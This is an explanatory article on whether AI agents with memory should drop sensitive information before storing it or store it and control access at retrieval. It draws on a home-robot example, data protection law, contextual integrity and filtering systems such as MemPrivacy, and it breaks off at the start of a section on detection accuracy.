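# Should AI agents refuse to record sensitive information, or store it and control access later?

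## What is the choice between not recording and filtering later?

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks for a user. Many now have a memory. A chat assistant can carry preferences from one conversation to the next, a pendant or a pair of smart glasses can capture a whole day of speech, and a home robot can do the same for everyone in the house. Memory makes these products more useful, but it also collects card numbers, diagnoses and private details about people who never agreed to be recorded. Designers can use filtering before storage, which means deciding whether to drop, blur, shorten or replace information before it enters lasting memory. Or they can use access control at retrieval, which means keeping the information and deciding at each request whether to release it, to whom and for what purpose.

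Suppose a home robot is in the kitchen with its owner, who asks it to order groceries and reads out a card number. At the table, a visitor named Marta is telling a friend that her doctor has diagnosed her with epilepsy. The robot's microphone picks up both. The owner meant the robot to hear the card number, which it needs for about a minute. Marta wasn't talking to the robot, and nobody in the room knows whether it will ever have a use for what she said.

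### From the microphone to the reply

Sound first reaches the sensor, where the available controls block all of it, such as a mute switch or a rule that turns the microphone off at mealtimes. The sound is not yet text, so a control at this stage cannot record the card number without the diagnosis, and muting loses both along with the grocery order.

The audio goes from the sensor into a buffer, a working memory that new audio overwrites within seconds or minutes. Speech recognition turns the buffered audio into text. The robot has to hold the full card number at this stage to pay, so sensitive material exists briefly even with a strict filter on storage.

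Encoding saves the buffer's contents to a lasting store. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agent memory, calls this operation "retain" and lists it alongside recall, delete and consolidate. In some agents the language model chooses what to save; in others the surrounding software saves every exchange automatically. Filtering before storage happens after information enters the buffer but before it is saved. Under the HEAMS rule "Do not retain the user's health information", for example, the software drops an incoming note about a medication schedule. Read literally, the same rule would allow Marta's diagnosis to be stored, since she is not the user.

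Whatever passes goes into the memory store, the searchable collection that the agent consults in later sessions. The same words are often also in the raw log, the unedited record of input, which includes chat history, audio files, and the diagnostic records that engineers use to trace faults. If the robot sends speech to an outside company's model, that company may keep its own log. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes activity logs of this kind as "shadow memory" and warns that a model serving many tasks can gather personal data from all of them, including data about people with no connection to any task. The AEPD also counts these logs as a safeguard, because they let an auditor trace what the agent did.

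Software also makes derived copies of a record (summaries, index entries and inferences). In HEAMS, consolidation covers merging and summarising entries. From one remark at the table, the robot might store a note that Marta has epilepsy, a line in a summary of the owner's friends, and an inference that she should not drive the owner to the airport. Deleting the note leaves the other two in place unless the delete operation also removes them.

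Weeks later, the owner asks for help with a message to Marta's employer about a shared project. The agent searches the store and retrieves several candidate entries, perhaps including the diagnosis. Access control at retrieval applies at this point. In Goel and colleagues' framework, a recall rule checks each candidate against the current request and withholds those that don't fit, but leaves them in storage. A designer can also add a check on the finished draft, though by then the model has read the diagnosis and may have shaped the message around it. Goel and colleagues argue that such controls belong in the memory system and should not depend on the agent doing the task, because an agent trying to finish a job will use whatever information helps.

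### What counts as refusing to record

Strictly speaking, an agent refuses to record something only if no recoverable copy outlasts the buffer, whether in the memory store, a raw log or a derived copy. An assistant that leaves a fact out of its memory store but keeps the transcript has still recorded the fact, though it has made it harder to look up.

ChatGPT shows how much not recording a fact can differ from filtering it later. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from chats. Deleting a memory leaves the chat in which the user mentioned the fact, and deleting the chat can leave the memory. To remove the fact, a user has to delete both and then check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the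 source in place, so it is a weak form of access control at retrieval.

Temporary chats come closer to not recording, since they create no memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, it disappears from view at once, and OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless legal or de-identification exceptions apply. A user may reasonably be content with these fairly short periods, but in both cases the chat is still recorded and then deleted. In its advice to organisations, the AEPD makes a related distinction between turning persistent storage off and prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

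When a storage rule drops an item, HEAMS logs the decision and the reason, which is sensible during testing. In the kitchen, though, a log line reading "dropped: Marta, epilepsy" would itself be a record of the diagnosis under the strict definition.

### Four outcomes

Designers have more than a yes or no available. The useful way to sort the possibilities is by what remains afterwards.

| Outcome | The card number | Marta's diagnosis | What someone could recover later |
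|---|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | The owner mutes the robot and types the number into a phone | The microphone is off when she speaks | Nothing |
| Sensed but not kept | The robot pays, and new audio overwrites the number | Speech recognition produces the words and the filter drops them | Nothing, provided no raw log or derived copy survives |
| Kept in reduced form | The last four digits | "A visitor has a health condition" | The reduced version, and sometimes a good guess at the rest |
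| Kept whole under lock | The full number, for payments only | The full remark, for a medical emergency only | Everything, for anyone who gets past the lock |

The top two rows have similar entries in the last column but carry different risks. In TechRadar's *Your wearables could soon remember everyone you meet*, researcher LiKamWa describes a vision system for wearables, still in design and testing, that would discard each raw image after processing it. For places or objects that a user does not want recorded, LiKamWa would stop the device from creating the photograph at all. Before an image is discarded, a fault, an intruder or a changed setting could cause it to be saved.

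Reduced forms of entries are less common than one might expect. The rules in HEAMS currently store or drop an entry whole. Goel and colleagues suggest extending them to redact one fact from an entry, replace details with coarser ones, or remove names. How much a reduced entry protects depends on who reads it. In a household with three regular visitors, "A visitor has a health condition" reveals a good deal, but it gives a robot that finds Marta on the floor almost no useful information.

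A device can treat each item of information differently. For example, the same robot could keep four digits of the card number and drop the diagnosis.

### Where the dispute comes from

This debate long predates language models. In 1945 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush imagined the Memex, a desk that would hold all of a person's books, records and communications on microfilm. Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell of Microsoft Research began building a digital version in 2001, with Bell as the subject. In "A Digital Life", Bell and Gemmell (2007) reported that the archive held more than 300,000 records, including 100,000 e-mails and 100,000 web pages, and that Bell had used it to give doctors the records of a 25-year-old coronary bypass. *Realizing Memex… Digital Capture, Storage, and Utilization of All Personal Information* (Bell, Gemmell and Lueder, 2008) argued that storage costs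 next to nothing and that a record of what someone heard, said and saw will be worth more than it costs to acquire and keep. They proposed to protect privacy by securing the stored records. In an interview with Knies, in *Total Recall*, Gemmell described a "Swiss data bank" so secure that the owner could plausibly deny that the contents existed. For other people caught in the recording, Bell and Gemmell suggested that it might be possible to obscure their images or speech.

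Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of information policy, replied at about the same time. His 2007 paper *Useful Void* argued that remembering had become the default and proposed restoring the default of forgetting through a mix of law and technology. His book *Delete* followed in 2009, the same year as Bell and Gemmell's *Total Recall*. Blanchette, an information scholar who reviewed the two books together, sorts the argument of *Delete* under power and time. On power, the book argues that institutions holding long records gain power over the people recorded, who begin to censor themselves. On time, it argues that having the past always available in full detail makes it harder to generalise from it, and so to decide well in the present. Mayer-Schönberger's remedy is to require users to set an expiry date when they save a file.

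The geographers Dodge and Kitchin, in *'Outlines of a world coming into existence'*, also published in 2007, wanted to build forgetting into the machine. They took six kinds of human forgetting from the psychologist Daniel Schacter and gave each an engineering counterpart. Sensors would sometimes be off or pointing elsewhere, details would fade with age, and some queries would fail. The log would also contain deliberate errors, such as the wrong coffee shop or a street its owner never took. Such errors would be a bad idea in an agent that acts on what it has stored. Neither this proposal nor an expiry date amounts to refusing to record, because an expiry date and most of Dodge and Kitchin's measures apply to information that has already been recorded.

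The third strand, data minimisation, comes from data protection law. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes it as a requirement to collect and retain only the data that a given function needs. The AEPD applies it to agents under the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, saying that an agent must store only the minimum necessary for its operation, whether the information is about the user or third parties. It also applies the principle to each step of a task. Software that checks an e-mail's grammar does not need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the e-mail needs the name but does not need to analyse the text. The AEPD wrote for organisations and excluded domestic use, but its reasoning applies well enough to the kitchen example. The card number is needed for the payment but not afterwards, unless the owner wants the card saved. The diagnosis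 is harder, because "help around the house" is so broad a function that almost any fact might serve it. New America sees this as a general difficulty with the principle, since agents depend on carrying context from one service to another and recombine data in ways that nobody can specify beforehand.

Lifelogging itself faded. In *Socio-technical lifelogging*, Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues found uptake generally disappointing and proposed selectivity as one design principle. Bell eventually gave up the practice, according to Computerworld's *Lifelogging is dying, right?*. Part of the problem was finding things in the archive; Bell told Knies that once he was saving everything, search became the difficulty. Language models have made that search much easier, and the ambition to save everything has returned with them. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told CNN, in a report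 carried by the broadcaster KION, that with assistants "the more they know, the better off they can complete tasks for you".

### The case for each

Bell and Gemmell listed what could go wrong with a complete archive. A court could demand it, identity thieves or an authoritarian state could get into it, and one mistaken keystroke could send the owner's medical records to the whole world. All of these dangers require a record to exist, which is the main argument for refusing to make one. Access controls have to protect against all of them for as long as the record lasts, even as software, owners and laws change. Marta can neither inspect nor change those controls, but if the robot never keeps her diagnosis, she does not have to trust anyone's later decisions about it.

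The case for storing information starts with the fact that nobody knows at the time of recording which details will matter later. Bell's example was arriving at a hospital where nobody knew him, with critical health information to hand. Storing a record also leaves its owner the option of deleting it later, while a dropped record can't be restored. Whether it is proper to pass on a diagnosis depends on who is asking and why, and a robot knows much more about that when a request arrives than when a visitor is chatting over coffee. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity builds on this dependence on context. Goel and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a memory that stores nothing would be useless even though it broke no privacy rule.

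Storing information keeps options open only for whoever controls the store. In the kitchen that is the owner or the manufacturer, but Marta has the most to lose. Refusal has a weakness too, because it relies on a filter that can pick a diagnosis out of overheard talk in the second or two before storage. The filter can let a sensitive item into storage, which is a miss, or keep out something harmless or needed, which is a false drop. Access control fails through a leak, the release of a stored item to the wrong person or for the wrong purpose. Someone who notices a miss in time can still delete the item, but nobody can undo a false drop once the buffer has been overwritten, or a leak once another person has read the item.

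## Can an agent tell what is sensitive at the moment of recording?

A filter on storage has to judge each item from what is in the buffer. In the kitchen, the buffer holds a few seconds of speech, the voices in the room and the time of day. This looks like enough for Marta's diagnosis, since any list of medical conditions will include epilepsy. Other information is harder to judge when it arrives. One listener may need to know about an allergy that another has no reason to know about, and a visit to a pharmacy reveals little until it is combined with other records.

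### Lists of sensitive categories

The simplest filters work from a list. The best-known list in Europe is in Article 9 of the GDPR, quoted in *What is in a name?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. It covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership. Organisations may process such data only under one of the article's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Processing includes recording and storage, so for a company that runs a robot's memory, the restriction applies as soon as its software saves a remark containing such data.

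Most of these are traits for which people have suffered discrimination. Article 9 has no category for financial details or secrets, so it does not cover the card number that the owner read out, a salary, a debt, a door code or a plan to resign.

Several American states have broader lists. The California Consumer Privacy Act includes most of the European categories and adds government identity numbers, immigration status, precise location, and the contents of mail, e-mail and text messages unless the business was the intended recipient. It covers a card number or an account log-in only together with the code or password that gives access, so the number in the kitchen becomes sensitive once the owner adds the security code. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act adds precise location and any data that a business collects from a known child, but the only health information it lists is a diagnosis.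 That covers Marta's remark but might not cover a record of someone's trips to the pharmacy.

Legislators did not write these lists for household secrets, such as the alarm code, the Wi-Fi password and the place where the family hides a spare key. In the wrong hands, these can do more damage than a record of someone's trade union membership. They are also hard to spot by topic, because a sentence like "it's under the blue pot" contains no sensitive word.

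Engineers therefore write their own lists. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, built a memory for chat assistants that looks for 37 types of private value in eight groups and treats everything else, including the user's tastes, as non-private. A user can read such a list, an auditor can check the software against it, and two engineers will mostly agree on whether an item belongs on it.

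A list cannot determine whether a given task should use the item. To test their system, Wang and colleagues generated 376 user tasks, 191 of which called for at least one private value. They chose that mix themselves, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often real households' tasks need private values. They chose not to simply delete these values because, as the tasks illustrate, an assistant often needs the exact detail to fill in a form or help with money or health.

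### One allergy, three listeners

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information from one party to another respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the set of conditions under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent or under a legal duty. Changing any one of the five parameters can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the example of an assistant that books a medical appointment, which should share the patient's name and relevant history but not unnecessary insurance details.

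Suppose the owner tells the home robot, "I'm allergic to penicillin." Over the following months, the robot might have reason to tell three different people about the allergy.

| Parameter | To a carer | To an employer | To a paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The robot | The robot | The robot |
| Subject | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Information type | A drug allergy | A drug allergy | A drug allergy |
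| Recipient | A carer who gives the owner medicines | The owner's manager | A paramedic treating the owner |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for safe care | Added to a message about a day's sick leave | In an emergency, without asking first |
| Does the flow fit? | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer depends on the recipient and the transmission principle. The robot had neither piece of information when the owner spoke, so any filtering at that moment would be guesswork. If a rule blocks the storage of health information, the carer and the paramedic won't learn about the allergy from the robot. If the robot stores the allergy, the employer may later read about it in an e-mail. Knowing the recipient's job would not always be enough, because an owner who packs antibiotics for a living would want the manager to know about the allergy.

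The filter does have some information to use, though. People who tell a household robot about an allergy usually want it to remember, and the robot can ask the owner whether to keep the fact and who may hear it. The answer provides part of the missing context in advance. It won't cover every case, since few people asked about an allergy over breakfast will consider whether their employer may hear about it.

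Under contextual integrity, a filter can also do some of its work early, because recording is itself a flow of information. The owner meant the robot to hear the remark about penicillin, whereas Marta was speaking to a friend and had not chosen the robot as a second recipient. A filter can sometimes work that out from the buffer by identifying who is speaking and to whom, without knowing what will be requested later. For overheard talk, this may be a better guide than the topic.

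The judgement is still hard once the recipient is known. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker has a language model identify all five parameters for each piece of information before an agent sends a message, then decide whether to withhold it. On the PrivacyLens benchmark, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. Spelling out the flow evidently helps a great deal, but about one case in twelve still leaked. A filter at the time of recording would have to make the same judgement before the recipient and the terms of sharing are known.

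### Harmless records that add up

A flow of information can look acceptable in every respect and still contribute to a disclosure. Suppose the robot notes that the owner visits a pharmacy on the first Monday of each month, sleeps until eleven on some mornings, and had a guest called Daniel who stayed overnight on Friday. An ordinary list of sensitive words would not block any of these notes, and each is useful to the robot, at least for deciding when to start the vacuum cleaner. Someone who reads several months of such notes could form a fair idea of the owner's health, relationships and, if the owner is a man, sexual orientation.

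A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the odds that the owner has a particular illness are 1 to 50, or about 2%. Suppose also that monthly pharmacy visits, late mornings and a request to stop buying wine are each five times as common among people with the illness as among people without it. If the three clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five:

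- one clue gives odds of 5 to 50, a probability of about 9%;
- two clues give 25 to 50, or about 33%;
- three clues give 125 to 50, or about 71%.

Real clues usually overlap, so the probability would climb more slowly, but the pattern is the same. No single clue raises the probability above one in ten, so a filter that examines items one at a time will pass all three. A filter that compared each new item with the whole memory store could block the third. It would then refuse the note that the owner has given up wine, only because that note arrived last. This filter would also fail if one of the clues were in the owner's calendar or a shop's records instead of the memory store.

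Language models have made this kind of inference cheap. In an early study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of real Reddit users and asked the models to guess facts about those users. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the test set as 520 profiles, labelled by hand with age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 84.6% of the time. When models could make three guesses, the best result was 95%. The models did the work at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people, and in a 240th of the time.

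None of those eight attributes is on the Article 9 list, so the study is only indirect evidence about inferring illness or religion. Human readers supplied the labels, so the test measured how well a model matches a careful human reader. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* concludes that models speed up an existing risk rather than create a new one. For a home robot, the speed is most of the risk. Hardly anyone would pay a person to read a year of notes about when a family sleeps and shops, but a model can read them while answering a question about dinner. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and there is no reason to expect its successors to be worse at this.

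Staab and colleagues also found that anonymising the text did not protect privacy effectively. This matters for filters because they do much the same job as anonymising software, which removes the words it recognises as identifying. If someone complains about missing the last vaporetto, a reader can infer that they probably live in or near Venice, even if the software has deleted the word "Venice".

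*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, cites research by Pan and colleagues on how the skills an agent learns from experience can retain sensitive information from earlier interactions. If the robot learns a routine for ordering the owner's refill and keeping the next morning quiet, that routine is a derived copy of the medical inference, even if no note in the memory store mentions an illness.

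Preferences that seem harmless can also reveal sensitive information. When Wang and colleagues created their test users, software generated each user's private attributes first and then chose "non-private" preferences to fit them, so that the profile would be coherent. Real people's preferences also reflect their private attributes. An assistant that masks a user's religion but remembers requests for halal restaurants and no meetings on Friday afternoons has still stored good evidence of that religion.

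### Indirect disclosure in European law

The Court of Justice of the European Union has dealt with inference of this kind. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations on its website. When the commission found that one director had failed to file, he went to court, arguing that publication would invade his privacy and that of anyone he named. According to Wyrick Robbins' *Special category edition*, the Lithuanian court saw that a partner's name could reveal that someone lived with a person of the same sex. It asked the Court of Justice whether Article 9 applied.

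In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the CJEU ruled that data liable to reveal a sensitive trait indirectly get the same stronger protection as data that reveal it directly, because excluding them could make the protection ineffective. The case concerned sexual orientation, but according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the reasoning also covers health, religion, politics and the other categories. By this reasoning, "Daniel stayed on Friday" can be sensitive data about both the owner and Daniel.

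The ruling makes filtering much harder. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warned organisations that removing the sensitive categories from a database may not be enough, because they must also check for proxies and inferences, which are hard to eliminate when machine learning is involved. A robot that discarded everything from which someone might deduce a protected trait would remember almost nothing about a household. The judges were considering a narrower situation, in which anyone with an internet connection could read the declarations, and the size of that audience was part of what made the interference serious. They also thought that referring to "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" without giving the name would be enough to prevent conflicts of interest. Similarly, a robot could plan breakfast from the record "a guest stayed on Friday" without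 storing the guest's name.

The European Commission came close to reversing this position in its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) reported that a draft would have limited the stronger protection to data that "directly reveal" a trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have remained sensitive, while a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. That standard would have suited filter designers, because software can look for an explicit statement in the buffer, but the owner's pharmacy visits would have been just as revealing as before.

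The Commission dropped the idea, and its final proposal of 19 November 2025 kept the existing definition of sensitive data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

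The package still includes an exception for sensitive data that an AI developer or operator picks up incidentally. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) welcomed the aim but asked lawmakers to clarify the scope and require safeguards throughout a system's life. Member states agreed their own version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The German site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains how that version would work for training data. A company could not collect sensitive data on purpose. If it discovered some, it would have to delete them or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Member states thus prefer removal and accept access control as the fallback. They also assume that some sensitive data will get in and be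 discovered only later.

Another part of the same text makes the legal status of data depend on the recipient, much as contextual integrity does. According to KIberblick, the proposed Article 25a would not treat pseudonymised data as personal for a third party who cannot identify the person behind them. The data would count as personal again if that party passed them to someone who can.

None of this is law yet, so as of December 2026, Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it still apply. White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its position. KIberblick expects that to happen in February 2027.

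### Items that are sensitive almost everywhere

A defender of early filtering can accept all of this and still point to items for which the later context hardly matters. A full card number belongs with the company that processes the payment, and a password belongs in the log-in box. A picture of someone undressed in their own bathroom has almost no proper recipient. A filter can exclude such items without information about who will ask for them later, because almost nobody who asks should receive them.

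Dropping card numbers and passwords also does little harm, because the owner can read out the number again or reset the password in a minute. But a paramedic can't ask an unconscious owner to repeat the allergy.

There are exceptions. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent answering an e-mail correctly attaches an applicant's résumé but withholds their Social Security number. If hired, however, the applicant will have to give that number to payroll. Similarly, a carer may need to photograph a pressure sore for a nurse. But these occasions are rare and easy to foresee, and the person concerned normally recognizes them. That person can then deliberately save the item in a password manager or a medical file, so the agent's general memory never has to hold it.

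The filter still has to recognise the item. Software can test for a card number because it has a standard length and a check digit. A password is harder to recognise because it can be an ordinary word, such as a dog's name. In speech, the best clue is often the surrounding sentence, such as "the Wi-Fi password is", which the buffer holds along with the secret. The case for early filtering is strongest for this small group of items, which does not include Marta's epilepsy, the owner's allergy or Daniel's visit.

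## How does filtering before storage work?

A filter can act at the sensor, just before the memory store, or anywhere in between. Later filters are more selective, but they depend on how well the software interprets the sensor data. The table lists the main methods from earliest to latest, as they might work in the home robot.

| Method | Input | Decision | What reaches memory | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
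| Not sensing | A button, a schedule or a map of the house | Is recording on? | Nothing while it is off | Everything that happens in the meantime |
| Passing on features | The full camera image | Which shapes or events may a program receive? | "One person, seated" | Any detail that nobody listed in advance |
| Place and scene rules | An image, sometimes with the images before and after it | Is this the bathroom? | Images from other rooms | Harmless images from the bathroom |
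| Detect and drop | A sentence or note | Does a written rule forbid it? | The remaining notes | The whole note, needed or not |
| Detect and transform | A sentence or note | Which words are private, and what should replace them? | The note with a reduced or substitute value | The exact detail, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

### Not sensing

A lens cover stops a camera from recording images without judging their content. A rule that keeps a robot out of the bathroom also works without judging content, as long as the robot's microphone can't pick up sound through the door.

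Another option is to record only on request. Microsoft has tried both this and automatic recording to help Windows users find things they have seen before. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, its Recall feature periodically saves snapshots of the screen once a user has opted in, and lets the user exclude particular apps and websites. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that Microsoft was testing Context Vault, an app that takes no automatic screenshots and has users add each item by hand. They can save web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio and video, according to *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026). The news site Windows Latest found the app through an unlisted page in Microsoft's store, and Microsoft has not announced it.

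Context Vault doesn't need software to recognise sensitive material during capture, because the user chooses what to save. The drawback, as Huculak points out, is that users have to remember to save anything they may want later. If an error message from Monday turns out to matter on Thursday, Recall may have a snapshot of it, but Context Vault will have it only if the user saved it.

Saving items by hand can still expose sensitive information. A screenshot of a group chat, for example, includes what everyone else wrote. The version that Windows Latest found can use AI models in the cloud, and it includes a server that could let outside tools such as Claude and Cursor read saved items. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption and per-app access controls but hasn't confirmed either.

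A home robot could work the same way and save only what follows the words "remember this". It would keep Marta's diagnosis only if somebody told it to. However, its microphone has to be on to pick up those words, so some sound still enters a buffer. A physical button would avoid this, but someone would have to walk across the kitchen to press it.

Software can also operate the switch. *PrivacEye*, by Steil, Koelle and colleagues, presents a prototype that uses image features and the wearer's eye movements to turn a head-worn camera off in privacy-sensitive situations and on again afterwards. Eye movements help the system decide when to turn the camera back on, because the camera provides no images while it is off.

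### Features instead of images

In 2013, two research teams tried to give programs only the parts of a camera image that they needed. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers*, Jana, Molnar and colleagues worked with the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for Microsoft's Xbox. One of their sample images shows a user's face, private drawings on a whiteboard and a medicine bottle whose label reveals a medical condition. A game that makes a cartoon figure copy the player's movements needs only the position of the player's body, but operating systems at the time gave it the entire image.

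Jana and colleagues proposed the recognizer, a part of the operating system that takes the raw video and passes on only a specified kind of object, such as a skeleton or a face. In the prototype, a program with permission for faces received about 100 points marking the parts of a face, and nothing from the rest of the image. They examined 87 Xbox applications and found that four recognizers would be enough for 89.65% of them: skeleton, hand position, voice commands and a blurred cut-out of the player. None of the applications needed continuous raw video.

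A recognizer lets through only the items on a list, whereas most of the later filters let through everything except listed items. If a recognizer overlooks an object, the object stays private and the game works a little less well, but a sensitive item that such a filter overlooks goes into storage. Recognizers leak when they detect something that isn't there, because the program may then receive a piece of the image that it should not have. On a set of photographs of objects, a widely used face detector had a false-positive rate of 10.6%. Blurring the photographs first reduced this to 6%.

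The other system, Darkly, was meant for devices that run programs from outside developers, including household robots. In *A Scanner Darkly*, Jana, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave each program an "opaque reference" to an image. The program can pass the reference to trusted functions, which process the image, but it can't open the image itself. For example, a program that makes a robot dog chase a ball can pass references from one function to the next and receive only the ball's position.

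For programs that also need outlines, Darkly blurs the image, traces the contours and discards those that are too small or too wrinkled. It uses both steps because contours alone can leave a credit card number readable, and software can sometimes undo a blur. Users adjust the strength of the effect with a dial that runs from 0 to 11. Jana and colleagues tested 20 existing programs, of which 18 ran without changes, and most worked as well as before even at the strongest setting. They warned that the resulting sketch can still reveal gestures or how close two people are, and thought it unlikely that anyone could remove this risk completely.

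Darkly still lets a device record. A security-camera program can use Darkly's trusted storage to save the real images to the owner's Google Drive, although the program never has access to them. To use this idea as a filter on memory, a designer would have to treat the agent's memory as another untrusted program. A robot could then remember that two people sat at the kitchen table until ten, but not what was on the table.

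This approach has not become standard. In a later study of 17 augmented reality systems and 45 applications, Kim, Goutam and colleagues found that programs often still required unrestricted access to sensor data. Filtering is also harder for a general assistant than for a game, because a game's developer knows in advance what data it will need. A robot's owner may ask where their glasses are one day and whether the milk has gone off the next, and each question would need its own recognizer.

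### Rules about places and scenes

A filter can check where a picture was taken instead of examining every object in it. *PlaceAvoider* (Templeman, Korayem and colleagues, 2014) describes such a filter for wearable cameras that take pictures all day. According to a summary from Indiana University, the owner blacklists rooms such as bathrooms and bedrooms. Software compares each new picture with those rooms, using specific objects as well as overall colours and textures, and flags matches for review before any application can access them. The software also analyses the sequence of pictures. A close-up of white tiles could come from a kitchen or a bathroom, but the pictures taken just before and after often show which.

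The camera still takes the picture, and the picture stays on the device until someone reviews it. The rule is also coarse, since it holds back a photograph of a leaking tap along with one of a person in the bath, but lets through one of a bank statement on the kitchen table.

A scene rule instead blocks pictures that show a sensitive object, whichever room it is in. Korayem, Templeman and colleagues trained software to find computer monitors in wearable-camera pictures, citing studies that suggest screens may be the biggest privacy concern for people who record their days. They tested it on pictures from 36 people. Someone who works at a desk would lose most of the day's pictures under such a rule, though they probably didn't buy the camera to photograph their own screen.

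Neither kind of rule helps much with speech. Marta mentioned her epilepsy in the kitchen, where most of the talk is about food.

### Detect and drop

A filter can work on the words once speech recognition has produced text. The simplest software looks for patterns, such as card numbers. A trained classifier labels each word or part of a word. Privacy Filter, a classifier OpenAI released in April 2026, sorts personal information into eight categories. A language model can apply a rule written in plain language, such as the HEAMS rule against retaining health information, and either keep or drop each note as a whole.

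Such a rule is harder to apply than it looks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, wrote several pages of instructions for their detector, much of it about borderline cases. The detector may let "I've been under a lot of pressure lately" pass as a description of mood, but "severe anxiety disorder" is health information. An 1,800-yuan check-up at a fertility clinic is sensitive, unlike an 86-yuan supermarket bill, because the purpose reveals more than the amount. A blood pressure reading also counts as sensitive, but a general remark about blood pressure doesn't. When unsure, the detector must choose the more protective level.

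The same paper gives example policies for an agent's memory. The agent keeps diagnoses, prescriptions and medical histories out of general memory. It keeps passwords and verification codes out of the logs as well, and advises the user to replace them. These rules at least let an owner find out beforehand what the agent will not store.

How much useful information a filter loses depends on how much text it drops at once. Suppose the draft note reads "Marta has epilepsy and is coming to dinner on Friday at seven". If the software drops the whole note, the robot also loses the record of the dinner. To keep that record, the software has to edit the note to remove the mention of epilepsy.

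### Detect and transform

Editing software hides or changes only the sensitive words. Masking hides part of a value, so a receipt shows only the last four digits of a card. Bucketing replaces an exact figure with a range, so a salary of 43,000 becomes "40,000 to 50,000". Generalising replaces a specific fact with a broader one. Chen and colleagues recommend this for location, with the agent keeping only the city or region if it must keep anything. For identity documents, they prefer storing the result of a check to storing the document, so a shop's agent might keep "over 18" and discard the passport scan.

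Which details the robot can drop before storage depends on what the information is for. Storing only the owner's year of birth narrows about 29,000 possible dates over an 80-year span to 365. That still hides the exact date, but it is useless for a birthday reminder, which needs the day and month but not the year. The owner's penicillin allergy can hardly be reduced at all, because a paramedic who read only "has a drug allergy" would know to be careful but not which drug to avoid.

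A placeholder keeps the exact detail available, by putting a label in the note and the real value somewhere else.

### MemPrivacy as a worked example

MemPrivacy uses typed placeholders, labels that show the kind of information but not its value. Chen and colleagues designed it for agents that collect information on a personal device such as a phone but do most of their reasoning, and keep their memory, in the cloud. It is meant to let the cloud service remember useful things about a user without receiving the private values. It works in four steps.

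1. A small language model on the device marks each private phrase in the user's message and gives it a type and a level. Level 2 covers information that identifies someone, such as a name or phone number. Level 3 covers information that could do serious harm, such as a diagnosis or bank details. Level 4 covers passwords, codes and other secrets that someone could use at once. Ordinary tastes and habits are level 1, which the model ignores.
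2. The device replaces every phrase at or above a level that the user has chosen. An e-mail address becomes `<EMAIL_1>`, and the next one becomes `<EMAIL_2>`. The device saves each value and its placeholder in a local database, and uses the same placeholder whenever that value comes up again.
3. The cloud service receives the edited message, writes a reply and updates its memory, all with the placeholders in place.
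4. The device finds the placeholders in the reply and puts the real values back before the user reads it.

Here is a sentence from the paper's sample message, with a placeholder formed on the same pattern.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Before, on the device | I've been having insomnia recently, and the doctor diagnosed me with mild depression. |
| After, as the cloud receives it | I've been having insomnia recently, and the doctor diagnosed me with `<MEDICAL_HEALTH_1>`. |

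If the user asks a month later what the doctor said, the cloud service can find this memory and answer with the placeholder, which the device turns back into "mild depression". But the detector's model answer for this message leaves the insomnia unmarked, so anyone who obtained the cloud copy would know that the user sleeps badly and has a diagnosis, and depression would be among their first guesses.

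#### How well it detects private information

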